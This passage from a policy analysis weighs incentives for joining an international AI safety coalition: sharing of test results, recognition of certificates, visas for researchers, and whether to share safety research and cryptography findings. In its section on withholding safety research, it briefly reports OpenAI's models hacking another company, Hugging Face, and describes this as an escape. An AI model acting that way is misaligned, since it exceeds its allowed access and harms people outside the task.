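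The Paris Call describes rapid alert systems as "essential", but on cross-border alerts its signatories only "recognize the value" of better reporting and of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help. It sets no deadline for reporting and does not say who would receive an alert. A coalition could fill this gap by giving members everyone else's alerts in return for promptly reporting their own incidents. It would still have to warn outsiders of an attack already under way, to protect its own members.

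### The Five Eyes as an information club

The Five Eyes have shared secret information among themselves for decades. Britain and the United States signed the founding agreement in 1946, and Canada, Australia and New Zealand had joined by 1956. Under the control principle, a state that receives intelligence may not pass it on without the supplier's consent. This rule makes each member more willing to share, because it knows who will see the material.

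The principle can also keep information from a member's own courts. In 2010 the English Court of Appeal ordered the British government to publish seven paragraphs about American agents' treatment of Binyam Mohamed, a British resident held at Guantánamo Bay. The government had argued that breaking the control principle would make the United States share less. In 2013 Parliament restricted the courts' power to order such disclosures. Members of an AI coalition would face the same conflict whenever a committee like Byrne's asked for evidence that another member had supplied.

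The Five Eyes also provide an example of how withholding information can fail to change the recipient's policy. In 1985, after New Zealand refused to admit ships that might carry nuclear weapons, the United States stopped sharing much of its intelligence with the country. New Zealand kept its ban and wrote it into law two years later. Its government evidently valued the policy more than the lost intelligence, and a state that disliked a coalition's AI rules might make the same choice about early test results.

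Sharing secrets also creates a crowding problem, because every recipient is another possible source of leaks. Suppose each member has a 2% chance of leaking a file in a given year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak that year is about 10% with five members, 18% with ten and 45% with thirty. A leak harms every member, as in 2013, when Edward Snowden, an American contractor, exposed British and Australian secrets along with American ones. A coalition that wants many members should therefore send most of them the findings early and show the detailed evidence only to a small group.

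The comparison is weakest on ownership, because the Five Eyes mostly share intelligence that their own agencies collected, while the most valuable evidence about a frontier model comes from its developer. If the coalition copied the control principle unchanged, Anthropic or OpenAI could veto the sharing of a finding about its own model. METR's terms suggest a compromise in which the developer could control the onward sharing of its technical secrets, but testers would remain free to publish their conclusions and disclose what they had left out.

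### What to withhold and what to publish

Some details, including tests and companies' research methods, should stay secret whether or not the secrecy brings in new members. A full record of how a model broke into a realistic network, for example, could show attackers how to do the same. Developers that expect leaks will also show testers less, so a coalition that fails to protect information would soon have little to share.

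One reason to publish the main findings is that outsiders face the same models. Someone using GPT-6.2 Astra can attack a bank in Jakarta whether or not Indonesia belongs to a coalition. Publication also lets other experts look for errors. For example, readers who did not know about AISI's set-up error would overestimate what the models had done.

Prompt publication protects outsiders, but it also shrinks the benefit the coalition can offer members. Suppose advance notice of a model's dangerous abilities is worth $20 million a month to a country's banks, hospitals and power companies, and four important models appear each year. If members learn the results three months before everyone else, an outsider loses $240 million a year. If the coalition publishes after two weeks, the outsider loses $40 million. Even the larger sum is only 6% of the $4 billion net cost of joining in the earlier example,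 so the coalition would endanger outsiders for three months without persuading many of them to join. It would do better to publish the findings quickly and offer members a place on the testing team.

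## Withholding recognition of standards and certificates

Governments also use tests to decide whether a company may sell a product. If a government accepts another country's tests, companies in that country do not have to pay for the same test twice. A coalition could accept certificates from its members and refuse those from outsiders.

Standards are hard to withhold. ISO/IEC 42001, published by two international standards bodies in December 2023, sets out how an organization should manage its AI work, including how to assess risks. Anyone can buy the text and follow it. Recognition is easier to withhold because it is a legal act, in which a government accepts a foreign certificate as proof that a product meets that government's rules. A company cannot copy it or buy it elsewhere.

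### What recognition saves a company

Mutual recognition between countries A and B usually works like this:

1. The two governments agree that their rules for a product are equivalent.
2. Each government accepts certain test bodies in the other country.
3. A test body in A examines a company's product and certifies it.
4. B accepts the certificate, and the company sells there without a second assessment.

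The Swiss Federal Council's *Mutual Recognition Agreement (MRA)* (2026) gives the example of a medium-sized Swiss machine-tool maker that exports mainly to Italy and Germany. One assessment in Switzerland covers all three countries. Unlike its American competitor, the company also doesn't have to appoint a representative in the EU.

Suppose a company in A makes a medical scanner that uses AI. The scanner would earn $50,000 a month in B until it goes out of date in five years. Without recognition, selling it in B costs the company more.

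| Extra cost without recognition | Amount |
|---|---|
| **Second assessment** | $200,000 |
| **Representative in B, at $20,000 a year** | $100,000 |
| **Six months of lost profit while waiting** | $300,000 |
| **Total** | $600,000 |

The company would earn $3 million in B with recognition and $2.4 million without it, so it would sell there either way. A smaller company that expected only $5,000 a month would earn $300,000 with recognition but lose $30,000 without it, so it would sell there only with recognition.

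If A's companies export 1,000 products like the scanner, recognition saves them $600 million over five years, or $120 million a year. That is 3% of the $4 billion net cost of joining in the earlier example.

Recognition also requires little work from B, which has to check A's test bodies from time to time. In return, its hospitals get cheaper scanners and more models to choose from. Recognition does not run out as more countries receive it, although each new member reduces the earlier members' advantage over their competitors. The main danger is a careless test body, which could let an unsafe product into every member state at once.

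### How Switzerland lost recognition for medical devices

On 26 May 2021, EU countries stopped accepting medical device certificates from Swiss test bodies, including those already issued. A new EU law on medical devices took effect that month, so the EU and Switzerland had to update their agreement. The European Commission's *Notice to Stakeholders* (2021) explains that the EU would not fully update it without a wider deal, under negotiation since 2014, on how Switzerland takes part in the EU's single market. The EU offered a transition period of up to three years for existing certificates, but the two sides did not agree on it in time.

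Switzerland had much more to lose than the EU. It sent 46% of its medical-device exports to the EU, while the EU sent only 5% of its own to Switzerland, according to ECA Academy's *EU-Switzerland*. The Swiss government kept accepting existing EU certificates because the country imported more than half of its devices from the EU. In November 2022 the Swiss parliament backed a motion to also accept devices approved in the United States, but the government was still working on the change in May 2025, as Casus Consulting (2025) reports. The change would give Swiss hospitals another source of devices but would not help Swiss exporters.

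In February 2026 the EU moved to sign a broad package of agreements with Switzerland that could restore recognition. Switzerland would have to keep its product rules in line with the EU's as they change. The package still needs ratification, probably including a Swiss public vote (MedTech Europe's *EU–Switzerland relations*). The package covers much more than medical devices, so it is hard to tell how much the loss of recognition contributed to the deal.

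The case shows that a large market can withdraw recognition overnight with little harm to itself. But Switzerland had already changed its medical-device law to match the EU's, according to Swissmedic's *New regulations applicable to medical devices as of 26 May 2021*, and lost recognition over a different dispute. If a coalition withdrew recognition over unrelated disputes, outsiders would doubt that adopting its safety rules was enough to get and keep it.

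### Certifying countries instead of companies

A company whose certificate loses recognition can still pay for a second test. In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) propose a much stronger penalty. An International AI Organization would certify countries whose regulation of civilian AI met minimum standards. Members would ban imports of products whose supply chains included AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries chips.

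In the scanner example, an import ban would cost the company the whole $3 million instead of $600,000. The loss to its country would rise from $120 million to $600 million a year if the companies could not sell the products elsewhere.

To be certified, a country might have to license the development of models that use more than a certain amount of training computation (for example, 10<sup>24</sup> calculations), the companies that train them, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. The organization would check whether the country had passed suitable laws and could enforce them. A small country could ask the organization to monitor its companies instead of paying to build its own technical agency.

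Careful and careless developers alike in a country without proper regulation would lose access to the members' markets, so the careful ones would have a reason to lobby their government for better rules. Certifying companies one by one would remove that reason, because a careful developer could get its own certificate without any change in the law.

National regulators would inspect the developers, which makes it harder for foreign governments to learn the developers' secrets. But the organization would depend on those regulators for much of its evidence. Trager and colleagues expect it might sometimes have to consider a safety standard without seeing the technical reasons for it.

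Trager and colleagues also address the problem that each member would prefer to leave enforcement to others. A country could be certified only if its own law banned imports from uncertified countries, so a member that kept buying from them would risk its own certificate. But Trager and colleagues warn that the requirement could unravel if a few large markets left.

The import ban would be hard to enforce against AI that companies use internally. A customs officer cannot tell by inspecting a car whether its engineers used Kimi K3.1 Pro to write its software. Anyone can run a copy of that model privately, so there may be no supplier's record to check either. The ban would work better against AI services that developers sell under their own names.

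### What happened to countries that failed inspections

Trager and colleagues draw on examples from aviation, shipping and finance. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, audits how well governments oversee their airlines but leaves enforcement to countries such as the United States. Ports can similarly turn away or detain ships from countries that fall short of international standards.

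On 25 May 2021 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) announced that Mexico's aviation authority did not meet ICAO standards. According to the FAA's *Federal Aviation Administration Announces Results of Mexico’s Safety Assessment* (2021), Mexican airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but could not add any. American airlines also had to stop selling tickets under their own names on Mexican-operated flights, so the penalty hurt them too.

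The FAA sent experts to Mexico several times to help its aviation authority fix the problems, and restored the country's rating in September 2023 (FAA's *Federal Aviation Administration Returns Mexico to Highest Aviation Safety Status* (2023)). ch-aviation reported that Mexico's transport ministry expected about 50 new routes in the short term.

The penalty seems to have worked because Mexico wanted the routes and had no substitute for the American market. It also knew which standards it had to meet and could meet them without giving up anything it valued. A government that sees AI as a source of military power would find a coalition's rules much harder to accept.

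The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets standards against money laundering and puts countries with serious weaknesses on a public "grey list". Foreign banks may cut ties with a listed country to avoid the cost of extra checks, even though the listing itself does not restrict any transactions.

Economists disagree about how much this matters. Some early studies found little or no effect. Kida and Paetzold (2021), in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, used data on 89 mostly emerging and developing economies and found that capital inflows fell by an average of 7.6% of GDP. Lagarda and Verastegui (2026), in *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, put the fall in banking and capital inflows at 1.3% to 2.6% of quarterly GDP. The estimates may differ partly because Lagarda and Verastegui tried to separate the effect of the formal listing from changes that banks had already made during the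 evaluation.

For a country that produces $100 billion a year, the newer estimate means that the money coming in falls by $325 million to $650 million each quarter. The country's income falls by less, because much of the missing money is loans it would have had to repay or investment whose profits it would have had to share.

Getting off the list reversed only 40% to 70% of the effect, probably because banks are slow to rebuild relationships they have ended. A coalition that relied on private companies to punish outsiders might have the same problem. It could certify a country that had reformed but could not make companies return, so the reward for reform would be smaller than the original penalty.

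Countries do carry out reforms to get off FATF's list. In June 2026 FATF removed Algeria and Namibia after they had completed their action plans, and added Iraq and Bosnia and Herzegovina (New Zealand Department of Internal Affairs, *Jurisdictions under increased monitoring*, 2026). Whether the reforms reduce money laundering is less clear. Lagarda and Verastegui did not test this, and they cite other researchers who argue that listing can push developing countries into superficial compliance. An AI coalition could likewise certify countries that have good laws but don't enforce them, unless it checked how their regulators treated developers in practice.

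### Certificates under the EU's AI law

The EU has the most developed system that an AI coalition could build on. Before a company can sell "high-risk" AI, the EU's AI Act requires a conformity assessment, a check that the AI meets the law's requirements. This category includes AI used in hiring and education, and AI in products that already need an outside safety test, such as many medical devices.

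An amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, delayed these rules until 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products (Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). One reason was to give companies time to get the technical standards they need to comply (Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*).

Recognition will matter for only some products. Companies will assess most stand-alone systems themselves, so those systems will have no outside certificate for another country to accept. AI in products such as medical devices will more often need approval from a notified body, an independent test organization that an EU government has authorized. Under the European Commission's *Article 39*, a foreign test body can do this work only if the EU has an agreement with its country.

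The AI Act encourages the Commission to seek mutual recognition agreements, but the Commission does not appear to have concluded one that covers the Act's requirements. In its *Overview of artificial intelligence regulation* (2025), the Swiss communications office (OFCOM) found that the Act affected 12 of the 20 product sectors in Switzerland's agreement with the EU, but that the agreement did not cover the new AI requirements. Unless that changes, a Swiss company whose product contains high-risk AI will need a second assessment in the EU from August 2028.

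An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows that an auditor has checked how an organization manages AI. It does not prove that a particular product is safe, so it will not replace this assessment. European standards bodies are writing separate standards for the AI Act. Customers can accept an ISO certificate from any auditor they trust, so a coalition could withhold little of its value unless members required the certificate, for instance for government contracts, and rejected certificates from auditors outside the coalition.

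Frontier models are the biggest gap for a coalition concerned about catastrophe, because the AI Act puts duties on their developers but does not require a certificate before release. The EU could therefore recognize every Swiss certificate for medical scanners without gaining any influence over how Swiss laboratories train large models.

### Which governments would join for recognition

Recognition would be worth much more if members required approval before the release of a frontier model. Suppose that ten members each insisted on their own six-week test, and that a developer had enough staff to support two tests at a time. Testing would take 30 weeks, or six if the members recognized one another's results. The extra 24 weeks could erase a developer's lead, since Raschka estimates that the best open-weight model is about three months behind.

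No such requirement exists in the United States, where the executive order of June 2026 ruled out compulsory licensing. The members would have to pass binding rules, which would slow their own developers too, before they could offer to spare anyone duplicate tests. They would also need a large combined market, or developers could sell elsewhere. Trade law limits how far members could favour one another's products.

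Companies may follow a large market's rules even if their own government joins no coalition, which is known as the Brussels effect. After the EU adopted its data-protection law in 2016, Apple, Google and other companies changed their privacy policies to keep their European customers. Switzerland plans narrower AI laws than the EU's, but a lawyer told Swissinfo that Swiss companies selling in the EU would have to follow the AI Act anyway.

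This gives the coalition some safety without recruiting anyone and also makes joining cheaper. If an outsider's exporters already follow the members' rules, extending those rules to its other companies might cost only another $100 million a year. The $120 million saving from recognition would then make joining worthwhile. Recognition is therefore most likely to attract countries that trade heavily with the members and already have similar rules. It gives far less influence over a country whose developers sell mainly at home.

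## Granting or refusing researchers the right to move and work

Governments also decide which foreigners may enter and work, and American AI research depends heavily on foreigners. According to The Economist, about 35% of authors from American institutions at the largest AI research conference in 2025 had earned their first degree in China, as many as had earned it in the United States. A coalition could let its members' researchers work freely in one another's laboratories and turn away researchers from outside.

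A government can choose exactly which researchers to admit, because an official checks each applicant's passport and decides each case. But it cannot take back what a researcher learns after arriving. Yang Zhilin earned a PhD at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh and returned to China in 2023 to found Moonshot, the company behind Kimi K3.1 Pro. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang 2025) uses Yang's career to show how closely the two countries' researchers remain connected.

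### Who gains when a researcher moves

A researcher who leaves Canada for the United States stops teaching Canadian students and may start a company in California instead of Toronto. Researchers are therefore a rival good, and a coalition member that recruits from another gains partly by taking from the other. The coalition as a whole benefits only if the researcher does better work in the new country, perhaps because more chips are available there.

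Visas also go to individual researchers, but their governments decide whether to join the coalition. A government may not see the departure of its best researchers as a reward. How much it loses depends on the kind of move they make.

| | Does the home country lose the researcher? | What can the host refuse later? |
|---|---|---|
| **Permanent move** | Yes, unless the researcher returns | A visa renewal, but rarely citizenship once granted |
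| **Visit of a few months** | Only during the visit | The next visit |
| **Joint post in two countries** | For part of each year | Entry, or a new contract |
| **Remote work** | The researcher stays but works for a foreign employer | Access to the employer's computers |

Suppose a researcher's work is worth $600,000 a year to her home country and would be worth $900,000 a year to a coalition member with more computing power. If she moves for good, her home country loses $600,000 a year and the host gains $900,000. If she visits for two months a year, her home country loses $100,000 and the host gains $150,000. But if the visit makes her 30% more productive during her ten months at home, her home country gains $150,000 and ends up $50,000 ahead. The permanent move produces more in total, but only the visit gives her government a reason to join the coalition, unless the host shares its gain.

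A coalition could put pressure on a rival state by admitting its researchers rather than refusing them, because losing researchers hurts the rival. Like Nordhaus's tariff, this would benefit the members that did it. The rival could respond by stopping its researchers from leaving, as China has begun to do.

### Where leading researchers train and work

The most detailed figures are for researchers who published papers at the NeurIPS conference. The think tank MacroPolo traced where those who published in 2019 and 2022 had studied and worked, and The Economist applied the same method to 2025.

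| Share of NeurIPS authors | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Took their first degree in China** | 29% | Almost half | Half |
| **Work for Chinese institutions** | 11% | 28% | 37% |
| **Work for American institutions** | 59% | 42% | 32% |

The share of authors with a first degree from China who had stayed there also rose, from about a third in 2019 to 68% in 2025.

The Economist used a random sample of 600 papers by almost 4,000 authors, so chance alone is unlikely to explain such large changes. But conference papers are an imperfect guide to who builds frontier models. Chinese academics often need such papers for promotion, while many leading American researchers work in laboratories that publish little. When The Economist looked at 483 people who contributed to OpenAI's GPT-5, including marketing and design staff, only 15% had a degree from a Chinese institution.

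Most Chinese researchers already established in the United States have stayed. Sheehan and Zhuang followed 100 authors from the 2019 sample who had studied in China and were at American institutions that year. By 2025, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had gone to Chinese ones and three were elsewhere. The sample is small, so the true share who stayed could plausibly be between 79% and 92%. More recent graduates may be less inclined to stay in the United States. The Economist found that 28% of Chinese authors with a foreign graduate degree had returned to China by 2025, up from 12% in 2019.

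Arrivals have fallen much more sharply than departures have risen. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States fell by 89% between 2017 and the latest year, and by 80% in that year alone. Arrivals were therefore still at 55% of their 2017 level a year earlier, and about half of the total fall came in the latest year. More researchers still entered the country than left (Fortune, 2026).

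A fall of 80% looks extreme beside other data. BCG's *Global Mobility Has Slowed, but the Race for AI Talent Has Not* (2026) found that cross-border moves by AI specialists fell by 12% worldwide in 2025. If the two datasets covered the same people and period, and moves to other countries held steady, the United States would have received only about 15% of all moves before the fall. It is more likely that the datasets count different people, since BCG follows 221 million highly skilled workers, most of whom will never train a frontier model.

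Stanford HAI reports that the United States has more AI talent than any other country. According to ThePrint (2026), its country counts come from Zeki, a firm that tracks researchers and inventors outside China. Zeki counts 220,520 in the United States, 50,460 in India and 48,520 in Germany. Digital Science, a data firm that includes China in its counts, finds more active AI researchers in China than in the United States, Britain and Europe combined.

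### The $100,000 visa fee

The H-1B is the main American visa for skilled workers. In September 2025, President Trump signed a proclamation that made employers pay $100,000 for each new application (Federal Register, *Restriction on Entry of Certain Nonimmigrant Workers*, 2025). The fee applied to people outside the United States without a valid H-1B visa, so employers could usually hire a foreign student already in the country without paying it.

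Over the visa's first three years, the fee adds about 3% to the cost of employing a researcher who earns $1 million a year, and almost 50% to the cost of employing a junior university researcher who earns $70,000. The fee therefore does little to stop a rich laboratory from hiring a top researcher, but it can stop a university from hiring a promising junior one.

Employers could not be sure the fee would last:

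- A federal court in Washington upheld it, and the US Chamber of Commerce appealed, as National Law Review reports.
- On 8 June 2026 a court in Massachusetts struck down the policy that put the fee into effect. Four days later the judge suspended the ruling, which brought the fee back, according to Klasko (2026).
- In July an appeals court refused to keep the suspension in place. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg advised that employers did not have to pay for the time being.
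- In September Trump extended the fee until 21 September 2027 anyway (The New Indian Express' *Trump extends H-1B fee amid push to restrict foreign hiring* (2026)). The Department of Homeland Security had meanwhile proposed a separate fee of $103,265 through the ordinary rule-making process, according to Bureaucracy Times' *A Court Struck Down the $100,000 H-1B Fee* (2026).

Large IT outsourcing companies reportedly registered 92% fewer workers for the H-1B visa (Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump Extends $100,000 H-1B Visa Fee For Another Year* (2026)). This is weak evidence about AI research, since these companies mostly supply ordinary programmers. The US government also began giving better-paid applicants a higher chance of selection in the same registration season, which would have discouraged outsourcing companies even without the $100,000 fee.

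Well-known researchers can avoid the H-1B by applying for an O-1 visa, which is for people with "extraordinary ability" and has neither an annual limit nor the $100,000 fee. Prizes and widely cited papers help an applicant qualify, so a promising student who has published little would find it harder.

### Competing offers and Chinese exit controls

Other governments are competing for the same people, which gives a researcher turned away by Washington a better substitute.

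| Route | Who can use it | Main attraction |
|---|---|---|
| **UK Global Talent visa** | Researchers and technology specialists with an approved body's endorsement or certain prizes | No job offer needed |
| **EU researcher permit** | Researchers with a hosting agreement from a research organization | Up to 180 days in any 360 in each of the other participating countries |
| **China's K visa, from October 2025** | Young foreign graduates in science and technology | No employer or invitation needed |

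In 2025 the EU also announced €500 million over three years to attract researchers. Using online career profiles, the European think tank interface found that over the previous year Germany, Finland and Switzerland had each kept a larger share of the AI professionals they trained. It attributes changes in where AI talent goes to visa costs, student routes and incentives to return, though profiles alone cannot show why any particular person moved.

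None of these routes depends on how the applicant's government regulates AI. If coalition members kept competing in this way, they would struggle to withhold mobility from outsiders, because a researcher refused by one member could apply to another.

China has also made it harder to leave. In May 2026, Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) reported that leading AI staff at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval before travelling abroad. In September, according to people familiar with the matter, the authorities told some AI and chip executives that their spouses and children also needed approval, even for short trips. Researchers whose families stay behind have a strong reason to return. 黃 (2026), in *怕都跑去美國？*, notes that the approval requirement is not a complete ban and that it is unclear whether it applies to every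 restricted person's family.

China's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026), which took effect on 15 September, lets ministries stop a citizen from leaving the country if the person breaks export-control or technology-trade rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security. DLA Piper notes in *China's new exit and entry regulation* that the regulation sets no time limit on these bans. The authorities do not have to tell the person about the ban if doing so could affect national security.

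The lawyers Song and Guan read the regulation as requiring a violation, so officials could not use it to stop someone just for working at an AI company. The travel approvals reported in May seem to go further, since they apply to people because of their work. Nobody outside the government knows how many AI researchers it has stopped. ChinaTechNews.com's *Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules* (2026) cites a human-rights group's count of about 136,000 court verdicts imposing exit bans in 2025, but that count covers all kinds of cases.

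Beijing can stop Chinese researchers from accepting offers abroad, so a coalition cannot count on visas to draw talent away from China. These controls also suggest that Beijing would not see easier emigration as a reward for joining.

### The deemed export rule

Under the deemed export rule, which came up in the dispute over Fable, a foreign researcher with an American visa may still need a second permission to do the job. The requirement depends on the country where the researcher most recently became a citizen or permanent resident. If a company would need a licence to send a chip-making process to that country, it also needs one to teach the process to the researcher in California.

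The rule exempts published research and people with permanent residence or refugee status in the United States. An employer that applies for an H-1B or O-1 visa must state whether the job will require an export licence. One department can therefore admit a researcher while another prevents them from doing the work. The June 2026 order against Anthropic went further by cutting off the company's own foreign staff from its two newest models.

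Suppose a company pays a researcher $1 million a year for work worth $2 million. The licence takes six months, and until it arrives she can do only unrestricted work worth $600,000 a year. The company loses $200,000 on her in those six months instead of making $500,000. If the Commerce Department then refuses the licence, the company has no reason to keep her.

A coalition that promised visas would therefore also have to promise licences, or exempt members' citizens from needing them. Because the rule is based on a person's latest citizenship or permanent residence, an exemption for Canadians would cover a researcher born in China who later became a Canadian citizen. Some members might consider that a loophole, but it would also let researchers from outside states gain access without waiting for their governments to join.

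### Mobility as a benefit of membership

The most developed example is the European Union, whose citizens can live and work in any member state. If a country leaves the EU, its citizens lose this right. Free movement between Britain and the EU ended for future migrants in December 2020, but people who had already moved could apply to stay.

Switzerland has free movement with the EU through a separate agreement. In February 2014 Swiss voters backed limits on immigration, and the government then declined to sign an extension of free movement to Croatia, a new EU member. The EU suspended talks on Switzerland's full participation in its research programme. Switzerland regained full participation in 2017, after ratifying the extension and passing a law that gave local job-seekers some priority without imposing quotas on EU citizens. Research funding was probably only one reason Switzerland took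 these steps, because it also risked losing other agreements with the EU, its largest trading partner.

Trade agreements offer narrower rights. Under the North American trade agreement, Canadians and Mexicans in listed professions, including engineers and university teachers, can work in the United States for up to three years at a time, with no annual limit on their numbers. The United States reserves 5,400 visas a year for Singaporeans and 1,400 for Chileans under similar agreements. In 2005, after a trade deal with Australia, Congress created 10,500 a year for Australians.

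The $100,000 fee did not apply to any of these visas. While it was in force, an American laboratory could hire an Australian from Sydney without paying it, but normally had to pay it to hire an equally qualified Indian from Bangalore on an H-1B. This gave the trade partners' citizens an advantage worth up to $100,000 per hire, though much less over anyone who could get an O-1.

Australia has a scheme closer to what an AI coalition might want. Under a migration agreement with India, it offers 3,000 places a year to recent Indian graduates in AI and several other fields. They can stay for up to two years, so India can hope to get many of them back with more experience.

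No AI coalition appears to have offered its members anything similar. O'Keefe, Belfield and Amodei focus on chips and other technology, and MIRI's draft treaty restricts researchers rather than offering them visas.

If a coalition gave a new member 2,000 short visits a year, each worth $50,000 to that country, as in the earlier example, the benefit would be $100 million a year. That is 2.5% of the $4 billion net cost of joining assumed throughout. The visits could usefully supplement an offer of chips or cloud computing but could not replace it. They would be especially useful to a country that trains more researchers than it can employ.

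### What refusing researchers costs

Sheehan and Zhuang's figures suggest how much a country could lose by refusing researchers broadly. If the United States had turned away all 100 of the researchers they followed, it would have lost the 87 who stayed in order to keep ten from taking their experience to China. Many of the 87 might then have worked in China instead. For the losses to balance, each of the ten would have to matter, on average, almost nine times as much as each of the 87. That is possible, since one of the ten was Yang, but an official deciding on a student visa cannot know which applicant will found a leading laboratory.

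A refusal also does less harm to China than it once would have. The Hoover Institution studied 356 researchers named on DeepSeek papers and found that, of the 271 with known affiliations, 145 had spent their entire recorded careers at Chinese institutions. Their training did not depend on American visas. The other 126 had worked or studied abroad, so foreign experience still has some value, but a government with this many home-trained researchers is unlikely to change its AI policy to get visas.

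Promises to admit people are also politically fragile. In an October 2023 executive order on AI, President Biden told officials to make it easier for foreign AI experts to come to the United States, but Trump revoked the order in January 2025. After the agreements with Chile and Singapore, members of Congress objected to putting immigration terms in trade deals, and the United States largely stopped offering new ones. Many British voters saw free movement as a drawback of EU membership. A treaty can make such promises more durable: the professional visas for Canadians and Mexicans have existed since 1994. But a coalition that relied on an executive order might lose the offer at the next election.

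Refusing people by nationality also punishes individuals for choices they did not make. The Economist reports that Purdue University in Indiana withdrew offers from more than 100 graduate students, most of them Chinese, after lawmakers asked about its researchers' ties to China. A company shut out of foreign markets may be able to lobby its government for better AI rules, but a student in an authoritarian country has almost no way to do so. Suspicion can also drive away people the host country has already admitted. Sheehan and Zhuang cite a 2021 survey in which 42% of Chinese university researchers said they felt racially profiled by the US government.

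A coalition could avoid much of this unfairness by screening individuals and projects for security risks and giving members extra places, while keeping ordinary visas open to everyone else. But the easier ordinary visas were to get, the less the extra places would be worth, because outsiders could use those visas instead.

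## Whether safety knowledge open to all can hold a coalition together

Once researchers publish a way to make AI safer, anyone can use it, including laboratories in states that never joined the coalition or paid for the work. A government that wants only the research therefore has no reason to join.

Companies face the same problem. Blomquist and colleagues point out that a developer bears the whole cost of its safety work while others get much of the benefit, so developers are likely to do too little of it. Several international groups have responded by urging governments to treat parts of AI safety as global public goods. Western and Chinese scientists who met in Venice in 2024 emphasized safety protocols and ways to verify them. A UN advisory body also included institutions and infrastructure for developing AI.

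Blomquist and colleagues distinguish between the public good, which is a low risk of harm from AI, and the tools and resources that help produce it, such as skilled staff and chips. An outsider that lacks these resources may be unable to use free research, even though members would be safer if it did.

### Why withholding safety research can backfire

Suppose a laboratory in a country outside the coalition has a 2% chance each year of causing an accident that would cost that country $20 billion and the coalition's members $50 billion. The members have a method that would halve the chance. Keeping it secret costs the outside country an average of $200 million a year and the members $500 million. The outside country's loss is only 5% of the $4 billion net cost of joining in the earlier example, so that country still stays out.

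Refusing to sell chips can make members safer by slowing a dangerous AI programme, but withholding a safety method leaves the programme running and makes it more dangerous than it would be with the method. In the earlier condition for carrying out a threat, *h* was the safety that members gain from a refusal. Here *h* is −$500 million.

AI accidents have already harmed bystanders. In July 2026, OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a different company. OpenAI later said it could have reacted sooner to prevent the hack, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). A method that helps a laboratory notice such an escape quickly protects everyone its models might reach.

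The calculation changes if a safety method also makes models more capable. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to give answers more like the ones they preferred. This training can make a model less likely to help with a crime, but also makes it much better at following ordinary instructions.

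Suppose the secret method would also make the outsider's models more capable, which would cost members $600 million a year in lost business and greater danger. Publishing it would now leave members $100 million worse off. Keeping it secret would also give the outsider more reason to join, because it would miss out on the extra capability by staying out. The safety research that most encourages outsiders to join is therefore the research that members have most reason to fear sharing, even with a state that has just joined.

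### The dispute over weaknesses in encryption

Findings that help attackers are the other main exception. In 2026, AI companies made several discoveries in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data private and proves who sent a message. They published some and kept others secret.

In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a proposed method for signing digital messages, and another on a deliberately weakened version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither attack affected any system in use. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thought the timing could hardly be better, because the world was choosing new algorithms and AI could expose the bad ones before they were adopted.

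The next discoveries did concern cryptography in use. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) said that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the mathematics that protects the internet. They had told the US government, which on 2 December urged a faster move to post-quantum cryptography. This newer cryptography, designed to withstand quantum computers, rests on different mathematics and does not share the weaknesses. The companies said there was no immediate threat to the public. They restricted access to the findings and did not publish their methods.

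The US National Security Agency (NSA), which both breaks codes and protects government communications, wanted to go further. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026) carries a Reuters report, based on two unnamed sources, that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI-powered cryptography research at the agency's request. Anthropic's pause reportedly began in October and Google's in November. The joint statement does not mention a pause. The NSA was also considering three rules:

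- People in the AI industry would need US security clearances for sensitive cryptography work.
- Companies would limit their customers' ability to find weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms.
- The NSA would see any significant code-breaking discovery first.

Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them.

The agency had serious reason for concern because the companies believed they could plausibly crack encryption with enough computing power, although they had not done so, according to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026). Some intelligence officials feared that China would steal the work. A pause could give companies and governments time to replace their old systems, since spies cannot steal an attack that nobody has developed. OpenAI's Sam Altman said the government was right to decide how such research proceeds.

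Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, had set out the opposing case the day before the joint statement. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, supports careful disclosure when a discovery threatens systems in use, but opposes slowing the research itself. People trust a cipher because many experts have tried and failed to break it. Goldwasser also argues that no one can assume mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. She has a commercial interest in the field because she co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but Anthropic and OpenAI cited her argument with approval.

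The disagreement depends largely on how soon someone else would make the same discoveries. One of Reuters' sources said the pause had delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, while some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind. If both figures applied to cryptography, about a month of the American lead would remain. They may not apply, because a laboratory can trail in general ability and still lead in one branch of mathematics. Rivals also learned from the December announcements that there was something to find.

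Keeping an attack secret for a while is easier to justify than stopping research, because anyone can already defend against the attack by adopting the public post-quantum standards. The secrecy can also end once most important systems have switched to them. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to switch their own systems in the first half of 2027, though governments and banks with older equipment may take much longer.

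A coalition would have to decide who may see such findings. One of Reuters' sources said that some non-American cryptographers might lose access to their own work if Washington classified it. Clearances that only the US government could issue would also shut out experts from other member states. Yet offering the attacks themselves as a reward for joining would be reckless, because they could leak. The coalition could instead warn members early about which systems to replace, without revealing how to break them.

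### How contributions combine

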